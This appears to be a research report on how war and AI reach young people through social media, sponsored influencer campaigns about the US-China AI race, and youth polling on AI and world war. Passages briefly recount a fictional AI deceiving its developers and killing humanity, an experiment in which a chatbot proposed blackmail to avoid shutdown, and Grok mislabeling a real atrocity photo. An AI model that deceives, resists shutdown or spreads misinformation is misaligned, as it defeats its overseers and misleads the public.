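People respond by asking whether the draft is real, and others post explainers, which can also go viral. In 2020 there were so many draft jokes that the Selective Service System, which keeps the register for a possible draft, felt it had to explain how the process worked. Governments can post war content too. On 5 March 2026 the White House posted footage of American weapons destroying two trucks, with "Bazooka" as the soundtrack. It drew 9.4 million views, according to Karuna Nandkumar and an anonymous co-author, who compared American and Chinese military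 videos for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

*From FYP To WW3* (Schueler, Kerby and colleagues, 2025) tested TikTok's recommendations around the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. Three researchers set up 12 accounts that appeared to be in the Netherlands. On each one, they searched for five neutral terms, such as "nato" and "nato leaders", and let the results play for 30 seconds per search. They then scrolled through the For You page for an hour, watching videos about NATO, its member states, war, the military or Dutch affairs to the end and skipping everything else as quickly as they could. A language model labelled the 1,231 videos from the feeds, along with 682 top search results for comparison.

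Soldiers, weapons and other displays of military power appeared in 23 percent of the search results and 40 percent of the recommended videos. History rose from less than 5 percent of the search results to 16 percent of the recommended videos, while protests fell from 6 percent to 3 percent. So the feeds moved from a current event towards military spectacle after only five to ten minutes of searching and an hour of scrolling.

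About 4 percent of the videos in the feed (roughly 49) mentioned World War III, compared with 3.5 percent of the search results (roughly 24), a gap so small that it could easily be chance. Speculation about future wars in general was somewhat more common in the feed, at 19 percent compared with 16 percent, but a slightly smaller share of it was fearful than in the search results.

The researchers had also shown TikTok that they liked military videos, so they can't tell us what an ordinary Dutch teenager sees. Their viewing habits are a weaker explanation for the shortage of protest videos, since they presumably would have watched those too. But many of the protests were probably connected with the summit, and the feeds had less about the summit in general. AI was not one of the nine categories, so we can't tell from the study how often it came up.

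### Videos made with AI

AI's much larger role in videos of the 2026 Iran war was as a tool for making them. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that five days into the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said it might already have broken the record for viral AI-generated images and videos in a conflict. His colleague Thomas Copeland reported that false or misleading AI-generated material about the war had drawn hundreds of millions of views. One fake showed a rocket hitting Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper. Viewers may get a false idea of the war from it, but they learn nothing about autonomous weapons or the rivalry with China.

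Some of these videos were made for money. PolitiFact found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-generated clips of service members, often crying as they spoke to their parents or partners. The fake military videos had 29.6 million views. Accounts that mass-produce AI videos also reach large audiences outside wartime. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* followed 354 of them, which had posted over 43,000 videos on all sorts of subjects and drawn more than 4.5 billion views, or about 105,000 per video.

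Other videos were propaganda. Explosive Media, a Tehran outlet, had little success with Farsi videos presented by people. On 7 March 2026 it switched to AI-generated cartoons in English with Lego-style figures. Most of the cartoons mocked Trump, and they became hugely popular, especially on TikTok. RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, a Canadian government report, links the outlet to the Iranian state, though the outlet denies this.

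Creators also use AI to depict past wars. *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (2026) looked at TikTok videos that put the viewer inside a historical event, and found that they mainly drew on wars, disasters and other catastrophes. About half the videos carried the hashtag #ai, so many viewers could see that AI was involved.

Videos about AI warfare itself are harder to find. *Fact check* (Steinwehr, 2026) examined a 48-second clip on X in which a dozen humanoid robots with machine guns train in front of snow-covered mountains. Social media users presented the AI-generated scene as evidence that China was building a robot army. In May 2026 the American defence department released an animated video in which its head, Pete Hegseth, calls for the country to "build the weapons of the future". As he discusses investment in military AI, an autonomous army gathers behind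 him and a drone blows up a cave marked with an Iranian flag. Both videos come much closer to the arms race story than the World War III jokes do, but they are only two examples.

Young people may most often encounter AI and war together when they wonder whether footage is real. Deepfakes and misinformation were the second-largest theme among the videos opposing AI in the Free Systems study. In Zhu's study, posts about authenticity increased fastest, and the odds of a post falling under that theme rose by 46 percent a year. People also dismiss real pictures. After an attack on an Iranian school killed at least 168 people, many of them children, X's chatbot Grok kept labeling a genuine photograph of the damage as an old one for hours.

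### Chinese army and Youth League videos

In China, official accounts have put military AI into videos for a young audience. During exercises around Taiwan on 29 and 30 December 2025, the army command for the area released an AI-generated film in which sharks turn into submarines, honeybees into drones and wolves into robots. The robots closely resemble a robot dog that a Chinese company sells. At the end, a swarm of humanoid robots joins the march. The film is partly about AI as well as made with it, but its threat is aimed at Taiwanese independence, and it is not about beating the United States to better AI.

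According to Nandkumar, the army posts formal announcements on WeChat, the messaging app that most of the country uses. It often posts playful clips that users can remix on Douyin, the Chinese equivalent of TikTok, and on Bilibili, a video site popular with Gen Z. One clip shows fighter jets and warships approaching Taiwan to a bouncy pop song. Its title, "So Close, So Beautiful, Go to Taipei Anytime", is adapted from a tourism slogan. The clip got 978,000 views on Bilibili and 96,000 likes on WeChat, where more ordinary clips of the same exercise got about 3,000 likes. Users have little freedom to object in public, though, so the lack of criticism doesn't prove that they approve.

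The Chinese military was trying to reach young people before AI video tools were common. Huang's *Can Chinese military's hip new propaganda strike chord with Generation Z?* describes rap songs, a recruitment video with pop stars, and a drama series that taught naval officers about gaming addiction and cyber espionage. AI makes such videos quicker and cheaper to produce.

The Communist Youth League, the Chinese Communist Party's organisation for young people, has used AI to look back at the Second World War. AI videos in which people speak with fallen soldiers became a new genre in the summer of 2025, as China prepared a parade for the 80th anniversary of the war's end, according to What's on Weibo's *Weibo's Summer of War Memories* (2025). In a typical clip, a Chinese soldier from the 1940s talks to one from today's army and is comforted to hear how powerful China has become. State media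 reposted and promoted the clips, according to Semafor's *Nationalist AI videos inundate Chinese social media* (2025), which included a still credited to the League's central committee.

Officials object to some patriotic war videos. In a notice that same summer, they criticised very short war dramas on Douyin as "anti-intellectual" and expressed concern about their effect on "young people's values", according to ORCA, a research organisation that follows China. Some of the dramas showed soldiers jumping out of the way of bullets or using drones in 1944.

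The American jokes about avoiding war mostly come from ordinary users, while most of the Chinese videos described here, which express pride in the army, come from the state or have its support. The contrast is therefore weak evidence of how young people in the two countries differ. Official American videos are a fairer comparison, and they look surprisingly similar to the Chinese ones. In March 2026 the White House mixed real bombing footage with clips from SpongeBob, Call of Duty and Wii Sports. Nandkumar thinks both governments want to make war seem less serious to people who have little enthusiasm for it.

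### What view counts leave out

View counts don't show how old viewers are. RRM Canada inferred from the characters' appeal to children that many Canadians under 16 had seen the Lego-style videos. That is plausible, but RRM Canada didn't measure anyone's age, and the BBC, CNN and other news outlets brought the videos to adults as well. YouTube views are even weaker evidence about young people, since a majority of Americans in every age group use the site.

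View counts also don't measure how many people watched. RRM Canada treats 83 million views as 83 million users, although one person may have watched several of the videos or the same one repeatedly. A White House cartoon showing Iranian officials as bowling pins had 103 million views. Only about a tenth of American adults use X every day, so if most of those views were on X, many probably came from abroad, from occasional users or from people who watched it more than once.

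High view counts don't show that people paid attention. Platforms may count a view even when someone scrolls past a video after a moment. A reader of the Free Systems study objected that videos with millions of views can have comment sections full of complaints about "AI slop", and that weighting by views treats the people complaining as an audience for AI. Likes give a little more information. The TikTok sketch from June 2025 got about one like for every eleven plays. A post on X saying that Trump's voters should be drafted first got far more views than the sketch (over 11 million), but only about one like for every hundred views.

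We can't tell from a like what a person believes. Someone who likes a joke about a military draft may expect a draft or may find the idea absurd. Some people also get news from these jokes. Sophia Hernandez, a 20-year-old student, told The Prospector (2025) that war memes were "kind of educational" and helped her understand events because she didn't really watch the news. She may have learned from them that American forces had bombed Iran, but we can't tell from view counts whether she also came to expect a world war.

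Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking teenagers to volunteer their TikTok watch histories, which the app lets users download. Schueler and colleagues used these records to recover the videos their 12 test accounts had watched. With real teenagers, researchers would know the viewers' ages and could count how many videos were about AI, war or both. They would still have to ask the teenagers what they made of the videos.

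## Who pays for messages about AI rivalry and danger on social media?

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI, a nonprofit with backers in the technology industry, was paying influencers to praise American AI and to warn their followers about China. Other groups pay for messages about AI too. Campaigners who fear that AI could wipe out humanity make films and sponsor YouTube videos, and people in China have secretly posted about American data centres.

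### Build American AI's influencers

IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises what Lorenz found. In the campaign's first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about everyday life, such as family routines or productivity. In the second, the organisers encouraged them to say that China's progress could threaten American jobs, personal data and national security. Marketing agencies reportedly offered some creators thousands of dollars per video.

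The suggested scripts had influencers talk about AI while cooking or looking after children, so the sponsors were probably targeting parents at least as much as teenagers. One woman who took a deal stood in front of an American flag and described how AI helped her in daily life. Other influencers refused because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to make their lifestyle videos political. IBTimes UK gives no view counts, so it's unclear how many people saw the videos.

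Build American AI is an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, mainly to argue that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate AI. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who head Leading the Future, said they would promote AI's benefits for workers and "expose and challenge the misinformation" of their opponents.

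China isn't an obvious subject for a campaign about which level of government should write the rules, but lobbyists had already used the race argument with officials to oppose many kinds of regulation. A warning about personal data also fits into a cooking video more easily than a case for federal law does. Supporters of the message also say that the competition is real. American and Chinese companies do compete, but that doesn't settle whether an American parent has much to fear from it.

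Influencers labelled some of the first posts as advertisements but often did not make clear who was paying. Even a viewer who traced a video to Build American AI would not have found a list of its donors, because American law lets this type of nonprofit keep them secret. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* identified one donor, the super PAC Leading the Future, from election records. It had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025. The super PAC's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

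American disclosure rules don't fit these videos well. The Federal Trade Commission expects people who are paid to endorse a product to say so clearly, but "American AI" isn't quite a product. Election law requires disclaimers on many paid political ads, but it mainly concerns candidates, and a video about staying ahead of China doesn't have to mention one.

Some influencers are also willing to hide payments. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes a test in which 35 percent of the TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm election candidates without disclosing that they were being paid. The test was about candidates, not AI, but it suggests that a sponsor who wanted secrecy could find influencers willing to hide the payment.

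### Half a million names

Build American AI also bought conventional online ads, which asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" by giving their contact details. According to Transformer, the ads had drawn 10 to 12 million views by the beginning of March 2026 and cost $500,000 to $600,000. The group then called the more than 500,000 people on its list "grassroots" supporters.

That works out at about a dollar per name. The slogan evidently didn't put everyone off, but people can enter an email address without feeling strongly about the cause. Some advertisements said that "Congress must act now" or called for a national standard, so people who signed up may have thought they were asking for stricter rules. But a letter the group wrote for supporters to send asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

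Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future addressed Transformer's questions about the campaign. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, dismissed the list as "vaporware". Carson is hardly neutral, since his group's only disclosed donor is Anthropic. Transformer may have a bias too, since its main funder gives money to work on AI risk. But the spending figures come from Google's and Meta's data, so they don't depend on the views of either.

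Build American AI has since put more effort into promoting data centres. By the end of August 2026 it had about $50 million and was starting a campaign for them in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group still spoke of leading the world in AI, but it also promised to protect families, communities and the environment, which may matter more than China to residents worried about their electricity bills.

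The influencer deals were probably a small part of the industry's political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The Center campaigns for tighter limits on election money. Its total includes donations from both Anthropic and the people behind Leading the Future, so the money didn't all support the same policies.

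### Paid posts in favour of selling chips to China

Some sponsored posts have taken a friendlier line on trade with China. In a November 2026 investigation for Model Republic, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles about AI, mostly without saying so. Many of the articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's policy on chips, including sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Only three of the articles urged caution about AI.

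Dowdell found the posts through their links, each of which sent readers through a tracking address before they reached the article. The address appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. This is good evidence that the firm organised the posts, but weaker evidence of who hired it. Nvidia stood to gain, but that doesn't show that it paid. One post carried an advertising label and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic's publisher, the Midas Project, is a critic of the AI industry.

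Someone who follows several of these influencers could therefore see one sponsored post describing Chinese AI as a danger to American families and another praising the sale of advanced chips to China, and both messages can be presented as helping America win.

### Meta and the American Edge Project

Meta was funding advertisements about Chinese AI through a nonprofit, the American Edge Project, two years before the influencer campaign came to light. The group spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on Facebook advertisements from February to June 2024, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. More than 150 advertisements claimed that regulating AI would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. Some opened with "URGENT ALERT" or told readers that the group needed 100 letters that day.

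In May 2025 the group put at least $1 million behind a single advertisement, "Values", which ran on cable television, streaming services and social media. The ad warned that "America can't lose this race to China" (Axios, 2025) and said that the future would belong to whichever country dominated "both open- and closed-source artificial intelligence". The reference to open-source AI suited Meta, which at the time let anyone download its main AI models and so had reason to want lawmakers to value open ones.

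People who saw these advertisements at least knew that they were advertisements, but they would have had to look further to learn that Meta funded the sponsor. Transformer added up the cost using Meta's public advertising library. The totals show how much the group spent on the message, but not how many people believed it.

### The AI 2027 film

People who want to slow AI down made one of the most popular films about AI and the rivalry with China. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a YouTube film by 80,000 Hours, had passed 10 million views by March 2026. It dramatises "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that could do a lot of good, and Coefficient Giving has long been its largest donor.

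In the story, a fictional American company builds AI that speeds up its own research. China steals one of the company's models and races to catch up. Researchers then find signs that a newer American model is deceiving them, and a small committee has to decide whether to stop using it when China is only months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using the model, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and regains control, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

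The film accepts much of the race story but draws the opposite lesson to Build American AI's. In the film, China is close behind and willing to steal, but the fatal mistake is trusting a dangerous machine out of fear of China. A viewer who stopped halfway through might mostly remember the Chinese theft.

By December 2025 the film had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing, or between nine and ten minutes per view. The average viewer saw 29 percent of it. Direct costs were about $50,000, and the makers put the total at roughly $160,000 including about 450 hours of staff time, or about 11 cents per hour watched. The film also brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers. The organisation's newsletter, which goes to 500,000 people, helped the film at the start, and the team kept testing new titles and thumbnails after the launch.

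About 97 percent of the people who rated the film on YouTube liked it. Commenters who didn't like it complained about how it set the United States against China, called it speculation or fear-mongering, or said it gave language models too much credit. One critic objected that the scenario depends heavily on its authors' intuitions and that viewers may not realise this. The critic also thought the film made AI experts sound more united than they are. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

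AI has improved so quickly since then that the film's timetable looks less far-fetched than it did to many viewers in 2025, and the survey may no longer reflect what experts think. But the first objection still stands, because the scenario is an informed guess about how governments and machines would behave, and part of it could come true without the rest. Viewers can easily forget this when they watch a polished drama with a single storyline.

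Another critic said the film told a story without making an argument. 80,000 Hours similarly felt that its own first two films had been "circling around the central message". Its third film, based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes through a full argument for why people might lose control of AI. It includes interviews with a congressman and a former adviser to Trump, and the makers explain where they disagree with the book.

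When asked what the films were meant to achieve, the makers said they had not yet settled on a way to measure success and didn't know how much impact they were having. They also lacked good data on who was watching. They guessed that an hour spent watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading their website, a hundredfold range that mostly reflects how little they knew. The film may have introduced many teenagers to the idea of an AI race with China, but nobody has shown that it did.

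### ControlAI and paid creators

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, pays established creators to reach their audiences, which are much larger than its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. One video made with creators was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

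These videos are mainly about AI escaping human control, and less about China or war. The article gives no prices for the deals, so their cost can't be compared with that of the AI 2027 film. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, talks openly about the deals and says they are needed because of a "massive awareness gap with the public".

Other groups pay for similar work. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 percent of what they made was about AI's effects on society, which could include human extinction or jobs. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, makes TikTok videos mostly about work.

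The need to attract viewers can push these creators towards the most frightening version of a story. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. The detail was genuine, but the title alone would have given people a poor idea of the experiment.

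David Sacks, who has started his own super PAC since leaving the White House, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is not evidence that sponsored videos lead to violence, and both men have an interest in discrediting the campaigners. The article makes a more serious criticism, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. But an expert can doubt that extinction is imminent and still want people to work on preventing it.

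Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, replied that he wants his audience to hear a range of opinions. He leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is "silly", but he takes the other side seriously and has also interviewed critics of the industry's hype without being paid. His answer is reassuring about his own channel, but it also shows that a sponsor can pay to reach a trusted presenter's audience without persuading the presenter.

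The campaigners' donors have interests too. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the most influential funders of work on AI risk, were early investors in Anthropic. Industry groups accuse campaigners of promoting regulation that would favour the company. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the views of campaigners who want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, a halt that would apply to Anthropic too.

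### The network in China

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two covert campaigns from the People's Republic of China. A social media team at a private Chinese company that works for provincial governments probably ran the first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon". The team asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for short English comments that would appear to come from ordinary Americans. The comments said that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills, and accounts on X posted them with pictures and links to real news stories.

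The second campaign was more closely related to an AI race. Its operators asked for cartoons and comments that accused the United States of seeking technological dominance, and specified that the cartoons show Trump but never Xi Jinping. X accounts linked to the operators also falsely claimed that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data.

Neither campaign drew much attention. OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre posts had spread meaningfully beyond the network's own activity. It placed the second campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far influence operations spread, because the campaign had stayed on one platform and most of its posts drew little or no response. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts involved.

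OpenAI is not a neutral observer, because it needs data centres, it was itself a target, and its president is a donor to Leading the Future. Its description of AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership" fits its interest in building more of it. Outsiders also can't check the prompts that led it to identify the operators. But its finding that the posts didn't fool many Americans is easier to trust, because the opposite finding would have made a more dramatic story.

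Some commentators have claimed much more than the report supports. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, called China an "extraordinarily influential" force in the argument over data centres and pointed to OpenAI's findings. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* covers a bolder claim, popular among wealthy technology investors, that China is paying local activists to oppose data centres. They have offered no good evidence for it, and a company writing fake comments doesn't show that a government is funding protesters. Local opposition can also be explained without foreign influence. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life.

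Chinese state media made use of the story about American influencers. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) called the Build American AI campaign "modern public opinion warfare" and presented it as an extension of US intelligence assessments and congressional hearings. The article offers no proof that US officials worked with Build American AI, an industry-funded nonprofit, and both could warn about China without coordinating. Still, the nonprofit made Beijing's case easier to make by paying for warnings about China that looked like ordinary people's opinions.

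### Openness, accuracy and cost

The three kinds of sponsor differ widely in how honest they are about themselves. 80,000 Hours put its name on its film, and ControlAI speaks publicly about its deals with creators. Build American AI used its own name to collect sign-ups but keeps its donors private, and some of its influencers left viewers unsure who was paying. The Chinese operators used invented American personas.

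Their aims also differ. Leading the Future's donors include people who could make a lot of money if governments regulate AI lightly. Most of the campaigners want rules that would cost AI companies money, even though some of their donors own shares in one. The Chinese operators were probably doing paid work for officials who wanted to weaken American support for the AI industry.

A viewer who learns who paid for a video knows what the sponsor might gain, but still has to check the claims. The accounts posing as Americans linked to genuine reports about electricity prices, and some of their posts may have been true. The makers of the AI 2027 film were open about who they were, but their story may turn out to be wrong.

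The campaigns' costs are hard to compare. Build American AI paid about five cents per view for its sign-up advertisements, while the AI 2027 film cost less than two cents per view and people watched it for much longer. But the advertisements produced a list of names that lobbyists could show to Congress, which may be all Build American AI wanted from them.

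## What do young people fear about AI, and is war among their fears?

When pollsters ask young Americans about AI, the most common fears are that it will take jobs and weaken people's ability to think. Many young people also expect a world war. But pollsters have almost always asked about AI and war separately, so there is little direct evidence on how many young people connect the two.

### Jobs and thinking

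In June 2026, 55 percent of American adults under 30 said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. It was the first time a majority of that age group had said so, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Only 11 percent were more excited than concerned. Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults of all ages from 22 to 28 June and published the results in August.

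The words "in daily life" probably made people think of chatbots and work. Someone who feared autonomous weapons but enjoyed using ChatGPT could reasonably have answered "more excited".

In the same survey, 73 percent of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reported that 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had already lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios adds that research suggests the real share of losses is smaller. Both could be true, since dozens of people may know the same laid-off worker.

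Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) found that 42 percent of Americans aged 14 to 29 agreed that AI made them anxious, and 31 percent agreed that it made them angry. Anger had risen by nine percentage points in a year, while excitement had fallen by 14 points to 22 percent. Curiosity was still the most common of the five feelings Gallup asked about, at 49 percent.

Gallup didn't ask people why AI made them anxious, but their answers to other questions suggest some reasons. Forty-two percent thought AI would hurt their ability to think carefully about information, and 38 percent thought it would hurt their ability to come up with new ideas. Eight in ten said it was at least somewhat likely that AI designed to complete tasks faster would make learning harder. Among those with jobs, 48 percent thought the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits, and only 15 percent thought the opposite.

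None of these questions was about war, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran on the fifth day of the survey. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed 1,572 people between 24 February and 4 March 2026. The share who felt anxious about AI was about the same as a year earlier. This is slight evidence that war news wasn't behind the anxiety, but many people may have answered before the attack.

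Sixty percent of young people who never use AI were anxious about it, compared with 28 percent of daily users. Using AI may make people less anxious, but it is at least as likely that people who fear or resent AI avoid it.

### China and leading the world in AI

Young Americans care less than older ones about winning an AI race. In a June survey reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 26 percent of adults under 30 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, compared with 56 percent of those aged 65 and over. Another 37 percent of adults under 30 called it somewhat important. More than a third of them said it was not too important or not important at all, compared with 11 percent of the oldest group.

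These answers are about priorities, so they don't show how frightened anyone is. A young person may not care about American leadership because China doesn't worry them, or because they dislike AI no matter who builds it. Dislike of AI probably explains part of the result, since people who expect a technology to do harm have little reason to want their country to lead in it. In February 2026, 48 percent of under-30s told the Pew Research Center (2026) that AI's effect on society over the next 20 years would be negative, and 14 percent said it would be positive.

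Politics may also matter. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call American leadership in AI very important, by 54 percent to 34, and Donald Trump has made winning the AI race one of his causes. Only a quarter of 18- to 29-year-olds approved of him in the spring 2026 edition of the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service*.

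Young adults are also less worried than older adults about China itself. In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, surveyed 2,148 American adults. *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* (Jin and Kafura, 2026) reports that 34 percent of Gen Z adults considered China's growing power a critical threat to their country, compared with 62 percent of Baby Boomers, born from 1946 to 1964.

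The report's title claims more than its data support. In the report, 43 percent of Gen Z adults describe China as a rival or an adversary, and 65 percent think it wants to become the dominant world leader. Harvard IOP found that 54 percent of young adults considered China at least a somewhat serious threat. The Harvard figure is higher than the Chicago Council's mainly because "somewhat serious" is a much lower threshold than "critical". Many young Americans are evidently a little worried about China but don't see it as an emergency.

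Their worries about China are also more economic than military. When the Council asked which kind of Chinese power was the greater threat, 47 percent of Gen Z adults chose economic power and 24 percent chose military power. Another 25 percent said China was no threat, compared with 4 percent of Boomers. The question closest to the AI race was whether to ban American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. Among Gen Z adults, 49 percent supported a ban and 46 percent opposed it, while 80 percent of Boomers supported it.

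The sponsored warnings about China described in the previous section therefore have not made young adults as a group see China as a critical threat. We can't tell from these surveys whether the warnings changed some people's minds, because the Chicago Council collected most of its answers before the influencer campaign began. The polls also didn't ask what people want governments to do when governments have to choose between safety and speed.

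### Teenagers

Many reports on "Gen Z" leave out its teenagers. The Chicago Council counts everyone born from 1997 to 2013 as Gen Z but surveys only adults, so its results include almost nobody born after 2007.

Two Pew surveys show that young adults are a poor guide to what American teenagers think about AI. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults similar questions about the next 20 years in February 2026.

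| Expected effect of AI | Ages 13–17 | Ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative for society | 26% | 48% |
| Positive for society | 31% | 14% |
| Negative for them personally | 15% | 37% |
| Positive for them personally | 36% | 20% |

Teenagers were more hopeful than fearful, while the reverse was true of young adults. One likely reason is that most teenagers haven't yet looked for a full-time job, whereas people in their twenties compete for the entry-level work that AI may replace. Pew also recruited the teenagers through their parents, and some may have answered more cheerfully with a parent nearby. Opinion was also getting worse at the time, but probably not by 22 points in four or five months.

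The difference isn't always this large. Route Fifty reports that in Gallup's survey, 74 percent of school students and 83 percent of Gen Z adults thought fast AI tools would make learning harder. Teenagers share some of the same worries but seem less sure that the overall result will be bad.

The Pew Research Center (2026) also asked the 354 pessimistic teenagers to give their main reason in their own words. Their answers are the best available evidence of what comes to mind first. Thirty-four percent wrote about people relying too much on AI or losing their creativity or ability to think, 25 percent wrote about jobs, and 13 percent wrote about misinformation.

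Another 13 percent wrote that AI was a threat or that people would misuse it. One girl feared that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans". Answers like these came from only about 3 percent of the teenagers in the survey. War had no category of its own. A few teenagers may have mentioned it in the 14 percent of answers that the researchers put under "other", but it can't have been a common answer.

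Teenagers seem far more frightened when a pollster gives them a list of dangers. In the summer of 2024, YouGov surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 18 for the Center for Youth and AI, a youth-led advocacy group. TIME reported that 47 percent were concerned about AI escaping human control, 58 percent about deepfakes and 59 percent about AI-generated misinformation.

Both results can be right. Pew asked only the pessimists, and only for their main reason. YouGov let people say they were concerned about many things, including some they might never have thought of on their own. If YouGov had put "AI starting a war" on its list, a large share of teenagers would probably have said it concerned them, but that wouldn't have meant they worried about it on an ordinary day.

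### Young people in China and elsewhere

Fear of AI varies widely between countries. In July and August 2025 the research firm GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories. It gave them a list of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and asked how serious each one was. According to GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, 40 percent of Gen Z in the United States called AI's dangers very serious, compared with 13 percent in China.

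GlobeScan surveyed just under 1,000 people per country on average, so each Gen Z group probably had only two or three hundred people. Differences of a few points mean little, but a 27-point gap is too large to be chance. Some of the gap may still arise because people in some countries choose the strongest survey option more readily than people in others.

The race between the United States and China doesn't explain the ranking well. Young people in India were as worried as young Americans, although India isn't one of the two main competitors. Young people in Japan and Italy, both American allies, were about as calm as those in China. GlobeScan points to worries about jobs and about who will benefit from AI. That may be correct, but GlobeScan didn't specify which dangers it was asking about.

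Wei Wei, a former correspondent for China's state television, also thinks the economy is the main reason for the difference. In *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, Wei (2026) argues that young people in the two countries have very different job prospects. Wei cites a 2025 Harvard poll in which 59 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their prospects. In a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people, 39 percent were concerned about AI displacing jobs, down from about 60 percent.

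The Chinese survey wasn't limited to young people, so the two figures can't be compared fairly. But the survey suggests that people in China aren't entirely calm about AI. The risk people named most often, at 46 percent, was that overusing AI would weaken their own abilities. The pessimistic American teenagers in Pew's survey gave much the same answer.

People in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Neither GlobeScan's question nor the findings Wei cites are about war, so the 13 percent doesn't prove that young Chinese people are unafraid of a conflict with the United States, or that the army's videos of robots and drones have reassured them.

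European teenagers seem fairly hopeful about AI. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) found that 59 percent of teenagers in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain expected AI to help society in the long term. Thirty percent worried about their economic future because of AI, though in Spain 48 percent did. For each of six harms the researchers asked about, between 56 and 72 percent of the teenagers were concerned. All six involved personal data, impersonation, or false and biased information. The researchers did not ask about war, so the results don't show whether it worried the teenagers.

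### How many young people expect a world war?

Pollsters were asking young people about a third world war long before politicians began talking about an AI race. The table compares four polls: Pew Research Center's *World War III and Nuclear Terrorism* (2010), a survey for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Emerson College Polling's *Democrats Maintain Midterm Advantage* (2026), and a British YouGov poll covered by UnHerd (2026).

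| Poll | Year | Who answered | Period | Think a world war is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 2010 | Americans aged 18–29 | By 2050 | 68% |
| ICRC | 2019 | People aged 20–35 in 16 countries and territories | In their lifetime | 47% |
| Emerson College Polling | March 2026 | American likely voters under 50 | Within 4 years | 75% |
| YouGov, in UnHerd | March 2026 | Britons aged 18–24 | Within 5–10 years | 46% |

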